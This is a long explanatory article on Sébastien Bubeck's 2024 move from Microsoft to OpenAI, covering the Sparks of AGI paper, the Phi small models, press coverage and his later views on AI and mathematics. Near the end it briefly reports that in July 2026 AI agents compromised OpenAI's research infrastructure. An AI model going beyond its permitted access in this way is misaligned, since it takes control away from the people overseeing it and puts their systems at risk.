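# Sébastien Bubeck's Move from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2024

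## Bubeck's work at Microsoft and the company's ties to OpenAI

Sébastien Bubeck, a French-American computer scientist born in 1985, worked at Microsoft for ten years before leaving in October 2024 to join OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had become known outside his field for two projects. In 2023 he was first author of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper about an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4, and from the same year he led Microsoft's work on Phi, a family of small language models. Microsoft said he was leaving to work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with broad human-level ability.

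A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its size is the number of its parameters, the values adjusted during training. Bubeck's last two years at Microsoft involved both GPT-4, which was among the largest models of its time, and the Phi models, which were tiny by comparison.

Bubeck began as a theorist, and much of his early work concerned the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has T pulls to divide among K slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns something from each pull on a poor machine, but it costs money. The "regret" is the gap between the gambler's expected winnings and what the best single machine would have paid over the same T pulls. In 2009 Bubeck and Jean-Yves Audibert found a strategy whose worst-case regret grows only as √(KT), and no strategy can beat that by more than a constant factor.

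Bubeck joined Microsoft Research in 2014 after three years as an assistant professor at Princeton. His Microsoft biography credits him with best-paper awards for work on online decision making (choosing step by step as information arrives), convex optimization (finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function) and adversarial robustness (keeping small changes in an input from fooling a network). As part of the robustness work, he and Mark Sellke proved a theorem about how large a network has to be. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n data points, but a network needs about n times d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in each data point, to fit them smoothly, so that a tiny change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. The theorem supported building large networks, which makes his later focus on small ones a little surprising. By early 2023 he led the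 Machine Learning Foundations group in Redmond, and a year later he was vice president of generative AI research.

### The Sparks paper

OpenAI gave some Microsoft researchers access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Bubeck and thirteen co-authors spent that time testing it by hand. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month of the release, he explained why they had not used the usual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the questions might have been in it, and most were too easy for the model. Exams for people were also unsuitable because they assume abilities that every human candidate has, such as remembering the previous day. GPT-4 outscored every human user of one website on a mock Amazon interview for software engineers, but Bubeck thought it misleading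 to conclude that Amazon could hire it.

So the group invented tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for mathematical diagrams. Bubeck reasoned that nobody posts TikZ unicorns online, so the model must have put together the horn, legs and tail from some concept of the animal. In *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, the New York Times reporter Cade Metz (2023) described another task, which was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile stays up. GPT-4 suggested starting with the eggs, in three spaced rows on top of the book.

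The tasks covered mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. From them, the group concluded that GPT-4 was "a significant step towards AGI", as quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). Elsewhere the group made the stronger claim that it was an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system. They seem to have been unsure how far to go. According to Metz's story, which Khaleej Times reprinted, Bubeck and Peter Lee, who led Microsoft Research, did not know how to describe the system's behavior and chose the word "Sparks" because they thought it would catch other researchers' imagination.

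Critics first objected to the choice of examples. *Microsoft Research Paper Claims Sparks of Artificial Intelligence in GPT-4*, a long commentary from the time, says the method looked largely like a display of tasks that GPT-4 had done well on. It singles out the paper's opening task, a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof itself appears many times in any large collection of text, so the model only had to make it rhyme, which it does easily.

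A more basic complaint was that outsiders could not check the paper's claims. The scientist and author Gary Marcus wrote the day after the paper came out that its central claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny", because OpenAI had revealed neither the model's design nor its training data. The version that Bubeck's group had used was not public either, and Microsoft said that the released one was less powerful. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate* quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who saw the paper as an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into P.R. pitches". Sap also pointed out that Bubeck's group had acknowledged in the introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation.

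The complaint about training data is the strongest of these, because Bubeck's reason for setting the benchmarks aside, that GPT-4 might have seen them, also applies to his homemade tasks. Without access to the training data, he could only be more or less confident that each task was new to the model. He could be fairly confident about the unicorn, but not about the rhyming proof.

Eighteen months before he changed employers, Bubeck was frank about what GPT-4 could not do. It produced text one word at a time and could not plan. Given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which single digit to change to reach a different total, it would pick a digit more or less at random, get the answer wrong, and then make more errors in justifying the first. It made up facts, including the gate of a McDonald's at Seattle's airport. It also could not produce new knowledge. Bubeck thought the cleanest demonstration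 of that ability would be to prove a theorem that no human had proved. These findings describe GPT-4 in early 2023, and later models have long since surpassed it.

### Phi and the bet on better data

The Phi project, by contrast, started with small models. Microsoft's *Tiny but mighty*, a company article of April 2024, traces the project to Bubeck's colleague Ronen Eldan, who wondered while reading to his daughter how much a model could learn from words that a four-year-old understands. The researchers drew up a list of 3,000 words and had a large model write millions of children's stories, each using one noun, one verb and one adjective from the list. Models of about 10 million parameters trained on these stories could write fluent, grammatical stories of their own.

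*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Bubeck co-authored, applied the idea to computer code. The researchers thought that most code on the web was poor teaching material, full of boilerplate and of fragments that depend on other files, and they set out to build something closer to a textbook. They first used GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 samples of public Python code for their educational value to a beginner. They then trained a simple classifier on the ratings and used it to cut a collection of more than 35 billion tokens (word fragments) to about 6 billion. Finally, they used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to generate just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, varying the topic and intended reader to avoid repetition, and a further 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

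Their yardstick was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, scored by the share that a model solves at the first attempt. With a network of 350 million parameters, unfiltered code took the score to about 12% and no further. Filtered code gave almost 18%, and adding the textbooks gave 20%. The full-size model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and reached 29% before it saw the exercises and 50.6% after. In June 2023 that compared as follows with other models, mostly by their developers' own figures:

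| Model | Parameters | Training data (tokens) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | undisclosed | 47% |
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% |
| WizardCoder | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3% |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 67% |

The jump from 29% to 50.6% may partly reflect the fact that the exercises have the same form as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues checked this fairly carefully, but their figures are weaker than their conclusion suggests. On the 71 HumanEval problems that had a close match among the exercises, phi-1 solved 81.7%. On the other 93 it solved 26.9%, slightly below StarCoder's 29.0% with a helpful prompt. When the team removed about 40% of the exercises and retrained the model, its overall score fell to 45.1%, still ahead of StarCoder's 41.5%. Colleagues who had not seen the exercises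 also wrote 50 new problems, on which phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, with GPT-4 as the grader. The two models were therefore about level on unfamiliar problems, which was still a remarkable result for phi-1, given that it was a twelfth of StarCoder's size and was trained on less than a hundredth of the data.

Three months later the team extended the same approach from code to general knowledge with phi-1.5. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text about them. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the only human-written material still in the training data was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code. Phi-3-mini followed in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, and Microsoft said that it did better than models twice its size. A year and a half later, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) still treated the advantage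 of textbook-style text over ordinary web text as a hypothesis to test.

Microsoft recommended its small Phi models for simpler tasks and for phones and other devices that have to work offline, and large models for complex reasoning. It did not present Phi as a route to the most capable AI. Bubeck said in April 2024 that a gap remained between small and large models, and that "maybe there will always be a gap". Six months later he left for OpenAI, which builds large models.

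### Investor, partner and competitor

Both of Bubeck's projects had already relied on OpenAI. The Sparks paper studied an OpenAI model, and OpenAI models had written phi-1's textbooks and graded its code. This was ordinary at Microsoft, which had tied much of its AI business to OpenAI.

The usual figure for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is $13 billion, which comes from Microsoft's *Form 10-Q*, its report to investors for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2024, two weeks before the news of Bubeck's departure. The report describes "total funding commitments of $13 billion", so Microsoft may have paid less than that by then. Microsoft accounted for the investment by the equity method, which means it recorded its share of OpenAI's profits or losses without merging OpenAI's accounts into its own. OpenAI was losing money, and Microsoft booked a net expense of $683 million for the quarter, compared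 with $137 million a year earlier, under a heading that mainly reflected losses on equity-method investments, including OpenAI.

Microsoft's ties to OpenAI were more than financial. In its *Form 10-K* (2024), the annual filing for the year to June 2024, Microsoft described a long-term partnership in which it put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products. Its cloud service, Azure, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and ran all of its computing. But in the same filing Microsoft also listed OpenAI as a competitor, both in AI products and in search and news advertising. It noted that many of its AI competitors were also current or potential partners.

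The overlap extended to individual products. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) advertises OpenAI's frontier models to Azure customers and, in the next sentence, Microsoft's own Phi-3. Microsoft also had a division, Microsoft AI, to develop advanced models in-house. In March 2024, the company licensed the intellectual property of Inflection, another AI developer.

Dina Bass's Bloomberg article *Microsoft artificial intelligence VP Bubeck to join OpenAI* (2024) called Microsoft both OpenAI's largest investor and its rival, a relationship Microsoft had set out in its own filings. This makes the move harder to interpret than an ordinary defection. Microsoft lost the head of its small-model work to a competitor, but it had a financial interest in that competitor's success and sold OpenAI's technology to its own customers. The two companies recently renegotiated their deal to loosen ties,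 according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s first advanced reasoning AI is here* (2026), and Microsoft now has its own flagship reasoning model.

### What "AGI" meant to each side

Microsoft gave AGI as the purpose of the move, and the term had a more exact meaning at OpenAI than in Bubeck's best-known paper. In its charter of 2018, OpenAI uses the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. That sets a high bar. A system has to work largely by itself, and it has to beat people across most of the economy, not just in a few trades. (OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis: heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles it published in April 2026 dwell less on a future AGI and more on present concerns.)

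Sparks used a looser definition of AGI, which did not involve paid work or autonomy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that the paper took AGI to mean a system at the human level. Its tasks were chosen to cover the aptitudes in a 1994 definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability. On the podcast, Bubeck described general intelligence as the ability to understand and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people, and he thought GPT-4 had it. He accepted his interviewer's label of "lowercase" AGI because GPT-4 forgot everything between sessions and could not easily learn a new concept. With memory and learning added, he said, it would qualify as AGI in capitals. He did not require AGI to have a body, be competent in every possible environment or make optimal decisions, since humans cannot do the last two either.

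GPT-4 thus counted as generally intelligent by Bubeck's 2023 standard but fell far short of the one in OpenAI's charter. Some researchers rejected such terms altogether. In Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and why are AI experts skeptical*, Noah Smith of the University of Washington objected that speaking of machine "intelligence" at all applies an idea about humans to machines too easily.

The Decoder, citing the technology news outlet The Information, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement added a financial condition to the charter's definition of AGI. To qualify, a system would have to generate returns of around $100 billion or more for OpenAI's early investors. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would have access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

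## What Microsoft and the press said in October 2024

On Monday, October 14, 2024, The Information broke the news that Bubeck was leaving Microsoft. Microsoft told The Information that he was leaving to continue his work on AGI, according to The Decoder. The Information also reported that most of his co-authors on a Phi paper were staying at Microsoft and planned to keep developing the models. Over the next day or two, other outlets took most of their coverage from that story or from Microsoft's short statement to reporters.

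The Bloomberg story by Bass is time-stamped 7:37 p.m. UTC, early afternoon at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle. Bass credited The Information with the news but had a statement from Microsoft. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In *Microsoft’s VP of GenAI research to join OpenAI*, published the same day, Juby Babu of Reuters quoted a Microsoft spokesperson, who said that Bubeck had decided to leave "to further his work toward developing AGI". Bubeck did not immediately respond when Reuters asked him to confirm this. Babu took the point about the Phi co-authors from The Information. On their own, the two news agencies had established little more than Microsoft's confirmation of the departure and its explanation for it.

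The two agencies probably worked from the same written text. Both spelled his name "Sebastien" in their own sentences but "Sebastian" when quoting Microsoft, which would be an odd coincidence if a spokesperson had talked to each of them by phone. The next day, Srinivasaragavan (2024) combined the agencies' two quotations and corrected the spelling in *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI*, published on the Irish site Silicon Republic. Srinivasaragavan also attributed the claim about the Phi team to Microsoft's statement. Babu's attribution to The Information is more likely to be right because neither quotation mentions the team, although The Information may have got the claim from Microsoft.

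Every report of Bubeck's motive goes back to one sentence from Microsoft, the employer he was leaving. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so it had reason to describe the move kindly, and it said it looked forward to "continuing our relationship through his work with OpenAI". Its account of his motive may well be true, but it does not explain why he had to change employers, because Microsoft was also developing advanced models and he had written his best-known paper on AGI there.

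Some paraphrases also went slightly beyond Microsoft's statement. Bass wrote that Bubeck planned to work with OpenAI on its goal of reaching AGI, then gave the definition in OpenAI's charter, although Microsoft's quoted words don't show which definition Bubeck had in mind. Tech.co, in *OpenAI Poaches Leading Microsoft AI Expert in Coup for ChatGPT*, wrote that he aimed to further his "knowledge" of AGI. Despite that headline, Tech.co judged the departure amicable, apparently based only on Microsoft's statement.

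### How reporters filled the gap

Reporters had no comment from Bubeck, so they quoted what he had already written online. Tech.co quoted his personal website, where he said he was interested in "understanding how intelligence emerges in large language models" and in using that understanding to improve them, "possibly towards building AGI". heise online's *AI researcher switches from Microsoft to OpenAI* quoted a public profile in which he called his group's approach the "physics of AGI". He meant studying a model at several levels, from single parameters and neurons to whole layers and the training data, to learn how the parts combine to produce such surprising behavior.

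These passages are better evidence of his interests than Microsoft's sentence, because he wrote them himself and was not explaining a departure. They support the idea that he wanted to work on AGI. But they describe work he was already doing at Microsoft, so they do not explain why he left.

Many outlets reported the hire in the context of that year's departures from OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder, had left in February and later founded an education company. Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May to start an AI company focused on safety. John Schulman, also a co-founder, and Jan Leike had gone to Anthropic, a rival developer. In September, as Srinivasaragavan recounted, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and research vice president Barret Zoph all announced on the same day that they were leaving. News of a plan to turn OpenAI from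 a nonprofit into a for-profit company came out that day too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the restructuring had anything to do with the departures, according to Babu. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Zoph was rejoining OpenAI from Thinking Machines, the company he had started with Murati.

The departures help to explain why OpenAI wanted senior researchers, and The Decoder interpreted the hire this way. Bubeck was an obvious candidate because he had early access to OpenAI's models and, as heise online pointed out, had helped to build GPT into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. This doesn't explain why he wanted to join a company that many others were leaving.

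Neowin's *Microsoft VP of GenAI research leaves for OpenAI amid AGI pursuit* came closest to suggesting money as a motive. It reported that many top AI researchers were earning more than $800,000 a year and that OpenAI was possibly restructuring to afford such salaries. But the figure was for the field in general, not for an offer to Bubeck. None of these reports gives pay, computing power or safety as his reason for moving.

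Bubeck does not seem to have explained the move in public since then, although he has given interviews about his aims at OpenAI. The closest he has come is a June 2026 post on X about a new colleague, in which Bubeck (2026) called OpenAI's research culture "unparalleled in my opinion" and added that he had said so many times. He wrote this after twenty months at the company, so it is weak evidence of why he joined.

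### What became of the Phi team

The Information's report that Phi would continue without Bubeck soon proved right. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) presented the next model in December and listed Bubeck among its 27 authors, all under Microsoft Research. The team tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 round of the AMC, a set of American high-school mathematics contests, because the questions were too new to be in its training data. The team was therefore still at work at least a few weeks after the news of Bubeck's departure. His name on the paper presumably reflects work he did before he left.

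Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained mostly on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. Earlier Phi models had largely imitated their "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4, but Phi-4 outscored its own teacher, GPT-4o, on two tests. It scored 56.1% against 50.6% on graduate-level science questions and 80.4% against 74.6% on competition mathematics, so the project Bubeck left was not failing.

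Phi-4's release two months later is weak evidence of whether the team would last, since the team had probably done much of the work while Bubeck was there. Later signs are mixed. Mojan Javaheripi, who co-authored Phi-4, is a principal researcher at Microsoft and its research liaison with OpenAI, according to an undated Microsoft staff profile. Weizhu Chen, who counts Phi among his team's published work, leads a group that trains both OpenAI's and Microsoft's own large models, according to another undated Microsoft profile.

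At least two Phi-4 authors, Yuanzhi Li and Cyril Zhang, appear to have moved to OpenAI too, since it lists both names as contributors to two models from August 2025. It also lists a Xin Wang, as does the Phi-4 paper, but the name is common enough that the match could be a coincidence. Two or three departures out of 27 would still be consistent with The Information's report that most were staying.

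### The guess that he would build small models

heise online thought it logical that Bubeck would continue with small models at OpenAI. The company had only one model built for speed and low cost, GPT-4o mini, which had come out that summer, and heise thought it had some catching up to do. Bubeck had also recently shared a *Nature* article about researchers who run small AI models on their laptops, in which he explained how Microsoft had trained Phi-3.

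Some support for this guess came ten months later. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that came with them, lists Bubeck as a contributor.

Whether these models count as small depends on the measure. Both are "mixtures of experts", meaning that each layer contains many separate networks, called experts, and uses only four of them for any one token.

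| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 14 billion |

Both models use less computation per token than Phi-4, but they have more parameters to store. OpenAI reduced the storage they need by keeping most of the parameters at just over four bits each, and the smaller model can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

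Bubeck's part in this work is unknown. OpenAI listed more than 120 contributors, including Altman, in alphabetical order and without roles. Bubeck's listing could mean that he shaped the training data or that he gave some advice.

In a blog post titled *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Sean Goedecke, who works on AI at Microsoft-owned GitHub, bet that Bubeck had worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss models and that OpenAI had trained them, like Phi, on heavily filtered or synthetic data. He stressed that he had no inside knowledge. His evidence was that gpt-oss, like the Phi models, did very well on some benchmarks but strangely badly on others, such as SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. He also saw a motive for training the models this way, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a model never trained on unpleasant text should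 be easier to keep well behaved.

The list of contributors supports the first half of the bet. The second half is harder to judge because OpenAI disclosed little about the training data. The data consisted of trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and OpenAI had filtered it for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge. This safety filtering fits the motive Goedecke suggested, but it differs from choosing text for its teaching value or having a model write it.

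The weakness on facts is not strong evidence either, because small models tend to store fewer facts however their developers choose the data. Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, against 39.4 for GPT-4o, but Abdin and colleagues attributed its weakness on facts mainly to its size. They had also lowered the score further by training the model to decline questions it could not answer correctly. OpenAI likewise gave size as the reason that gpt-oss-20b lagged on tests that depend more on knowledge.

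The models also work very differently. The gpt-oss models are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using methods similar to those for its o3 model. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. The Phi-4 team had put such models in a different class from their own because they cost so much more to run. "Basically Phi-5" therefore seems too strong, even if Bubeck and his former colleagues did bring some of their methods with them.

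### His role at OpenAI

Babu had reported that it was unclear what Bubeck would do at OpenAI, and later descriptions only partly settle this. Bubeck had been a vice president at Microsoft, and Neowin noticed that his LinkedIn profile listed a new position there, as "VP AI" and distinguished scientist, that had begun only in September 2024. Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*, an undated profile from after the move, lists his title at OpenAI as "member of technical staff". OpenAI uses that title for researchers and engineers at many levels, so although it sounds much more modest, it does not show that he had taken a more junior job, or what he was working on.

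On September 9, 2026, nearly two years after Bubeck left Microsoft, Loupia (2026) described his role at OpenAI more specifically. In *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, published on the French technology site Clubic, Loupia wrote that Bubeck leads the company's research in mathematics. The article was about a dispute over a proof concerning the equations of fluid flow, and the description may be Loupia's own summary rather than an official title. Even so, it differs greatly from the work on small models that heise online had expected.

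## What Bubeck says he is working toward

In interviews since the move, Bubeck has described how he changed his mind about language models. He gave his fullest account in a June 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, with Peter Lee and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had not impressed him much because he thought it was only parroting the web. Then in 2021 OpenAI introduced its image generator, DALL-E, with a picture of an avocado-shaped chair. The picture shocked him because the model seemed to have grasped both concepts well enough to merge them.

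He still thought that such models could not reason, and he set out to prove it as a theorem about the autoregressive transformer, the word-by-word design behind the GPT models. After a year he had "something reasonable to show" and took it to a meeting with Gates and Lee, along with an example of a task that he believed no language model could do. Gates had recently seen OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 at a dinner at his house and suggested trying the task on it. GPT-4 solved it on the spot, which Bubeck said "just changed my life".

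One solved example is enough to disprove a claim of impossibility, but it cannot show how far the ability extends. Bubeck did not tell listeners what the example was, so they have to take his word for its difficulty. The story explains why a theorist dropped what he was doing to study GPT-4, but it explains less about his move to OpenAI, because the meeting took place at Microsoft at least a year and a half before he left.

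### From mathematics to AGI

By April 2026 Bubeck was arguing that being good at mathematics would help AI models with "many, many other things". He made the case in *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, an episode of OpenAI's podcast, alongside Ernest Ryu, a former UCLA mathematician who had recently joined the company. His claim was more modest than that of the host, Andrew Mayne, who promised to explain "why you need math to reach AGI". The Decoder kept Mayne's framing in its headline, *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

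Bubeck first argued that mathematics had been "the perfect benchmark" for four years of progress, because its questions are unambiguous and people can agree on whether an answer is correct. He made an exception for research-level work, where answers are harder to judge. He also thought the models had more or less used up mathematics as a benchmark.

His next premise was that a hard problem takes days, weeks or even years of thought, and that a single mistake anywhere in the chain destroys the whole argument. Some simple arithmetic, not Bubeck's own, illustrates this. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and errors occur independently. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get the whole proof right only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 90%. A model that makes errors on 1% of steps can also reach 99.9% by catching and repairing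 nine in ten of them. Errors in real proofs are not independent, but the example shows why Bubeck cares so much about models that can correct themselves.

He then argued that this habit of self-correction should carry over to other subjects. He said schools teach mathematics for the same reason, to train people to think logically. Because OpenAI's training techniques are, by his account, not specific to mathematics, he expected similar progress in all the sciences, with mathematics ahead partly because progress there is easy to see.

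The argument depends on that transfer, which Bubeck said "we are hoping" for. He was more confident about the other sciences, speaking of "full expectation", but he described no experiment that tested either claim. He had sounded more doubtful ten months earlier on Lee's podcast, where he said he did not particularly believe in a single AGI that knows everything, since even humans have to specialize. He said he had done a lot of "reinforcement learning", or training by trial and reward, on mathematics without improving in other respects, and drew laughter when he added that he had "probably degraded".

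That was partly a joke, but he was serious when he said in the same conversation that nobody understands how these models generalize. Because nobody could guarantee that a model would work in a truly new situation, he expected doctors, lawyers and programmers to keep their jobs for a long time. These views are hard to reconcile with much confidence that skills learned in mathematics will transfer to biology.

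A more practical objection is also that training of this kind works best when a computer can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. A laboratory experiment in biology may take weeks and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. The forum post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario in which training "struggles to generalize beyond problems with easily evaluated answers". In that scenario, AI also makes little headway on problems that take people more than a few hours. That part has held up poorly, but the concern about checking answers has held up better. Mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced furthest, both allow quick checks.

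Bubeck agreed with Gates that AI would change medical discovery sooner than patient care, because people can verify a discovery, for example by running a protocol in the lab. On this view, results in biology can also be checked, but only slowly, so a model needs to be able to keep working for as long as the experiments take.

### AGI time and the automated researcher

Bubeck tracks progress toward such a model in "AGI time", his term for how long a stretch of human thinking an AI can reproduce. By his estimate, models in early 2024 could imitate a high-school student thinking for a few minutes, and by April 2026 they could imitate a researcher for several days to a week. He wanted to reach weeks and then months.

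This makes AGI a matter of degree, whereas OpenAI's charter treats it as a threshold. It is also a loose measure, because Bubeck did not specify which tasks count, how often the model has to succeed or how much help it may have. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how its own researchers use AI agents, found that among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of those the agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Whether those agents had reached "AGI hours" depends on whether that help is allowed.

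Extending the trend, Bubeck predicted systems that could think for weeks within a year and for years within two, but he said he didn't think anyone knew exactly how to get to weeks and months. Ryu said one obstacle was that a model can take into account only a limited amount of text in a single session, which he put at roughly 50 pages of a mathematics paper. The thinking behind even a short paper is far longer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets around the limit by periodically condensing its earlier conversation. Ryu expected this to work in mathematics too, where people already condense a day's ideas into notes and pick them up again a week later.

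Bubeck says he is working toward what OpenAI calls an automated researcher, a model or group of models that would work on its own for a long time. He compared the current way of working with AI models to a professor supervising a student, who goes away with a problem, comes back, and gets more guidance. He doubted that this approach could produce real breakthroughs on longstanding problems, or in parts of biology that need many experiments.

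The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted in an October 2025 livestream that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept the March 2028 date for the full automated researcher.

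Bubeck talked mostly about mathematics and biology, but OpenAI's immediate aim is narrower. It wants the automated researcher to advance AI itself, including alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). People still direct the work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, but high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output. This arrangement is much closer to the professor and student Bubeck described than to a researcher working alone.

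Safety problems have already interrupted this work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). He suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such limits might well slow progress toward the 2028 target he had announced.

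### Two public debates

Bubeck had been defending his expectations in public since shortly after the move. On December 5, 2024, he debated Tom McCoy of Yale University at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. He spoke in favor of the motion that the current methodology of scaling LLMs was enough to generate the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures (Simons Institute, *Debate*, 2024). The motion's example was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

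This is almost certainly the debate he described on OpenAI's podcast, where he said it took place a year and a half earlier at a workshop with other mathematicians. He recalled that about 80% of the room at first thought scaling LLMs could not help resolve major open problems, and that the room was split about evenly by the end.

McCoy also spoke that day. In the abstract of *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (McCoy, 2024), he argued that researchers need to compare a model's abilities with its training data to see whether those abilities go beyond the data and whether they come from deeper abstractions or shallow rules of thumb. Critics of the Sparks paper had asked for much the same thing.

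Bubeck said that in hindsight the doubters in the room were "just so wrong", because within eight months models were starting to do research-level mathematics. He was right about the outcome. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* was announcing results on problems as prominent as the Kakeya conjecture. It is less clear that he was right about the motion as worded. He had argued in 2024 that the existing methodology would suffice, but in the podcast he called the question of whether "scaling alone" would be enough "a wrong framing", because OpenAI had also done a lot of innovative research, and he could not attribute the leap in 2025 to any single element. If the breakthroughs also needed new methods, the skeptics had a point about how AI would get there, though they underestimated how soon.

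Bubeck told *Nature* in May 2026 that people had suspected "some fundamental obstruction" would keep LLMs from ever going beyond their training data. He had once spent a year trying to prove something similar. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that he now thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous AI matches and then surpasses the greatest mathematicians.

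His other debate, on March 25, 2025, was about understanding. He faced Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist whose co-written 2021 paper gave critics of language models the phrase "stochastic parrot". The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) recounts Bender's argument that people understand language using much more than words, including context and cues from the speaker, while a language model learns only from the form of the words. When its replies seem to make sense, she argued, the reader is making sense of them. Bender called the claim that such systems understand extraordinary and said it needed extraordinary evidence, drawn from data that companies do not hide. Without such evidence, a good answer may show only how closely a model fits its training text.

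Bender also warned that people who believe a chatbot has a mind are likely to make bad decisions, and that synthetic text can be worse than nothing in schools, hospitals and courts that are already under strain. She urged people to refuse it there and insisted that no technology is inevitable.

Bubeck agreed that benchmarks cannot show understanding and that treating chatbots as people is "not great", in the museum's paraphrase. He disliked the term "AI", because the models are intelligent in a different way from humans. But he thought understanding was "in the eye of the beholder" and that people could judge it only by probing a system themselves. He suggested they ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more, and he ended by calling the models both parrot and spark.

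Bubeck and Bender were partly answering different questions. A calculator can help someone understand arithmetic without understanding anything itself, so Bubeck's test does not refute Bender. New proofs are better evidence against the idea that models only reproduce their training text, since a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. But they do not settle whether a model attaches meaning to words, which was Bender's main point.

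### His worries about AI

On OpenAI's podcast, Bubeck worried most that people would rely too heavily on AI. He feared they would "hand the keys to the castle" to AI systems and stop doing the slow work that builds expertise, such as spending weeks trying to understand a difficult result. They might instead ask ChatGPT for a simpler explanation and understand it less deeply. Ryu saw the same danger in programming, where students no longer have to struggle with a debugger.

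Bubeck also warned about the false proofs, tens of pages long, that non-mathematicians had written with AI. He suggested that AI could flag doubtful passages for human reviewers, who would still decide what to accept. Ryu wanted authors to stake their reputations on whatever their AI agents produced. Bubeck took the false proofs as a sign that expertise was "even more valuable than it ever was", and he said that thousands of people without mathematical training were not suddenly proving new results. That is true, but some were doing so. The same month, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem, and Castelvecchi reported that the method surprised specialists.

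Bubeck reacted most strongly when Mayne mentioned people who say the world will no longer need scientists. "Please do not say that," he told listeners, and he called for more scientists than ever and for universities to reclaim their role. Yet minutes earlier he had said that within a year or two models could do "more or less everything that human researchers do". He reconciled the two by arguing that people do science to understand the world and cure diseases, and an AI does not care about curing diseases, so humans have to stay in control and choose the problems.

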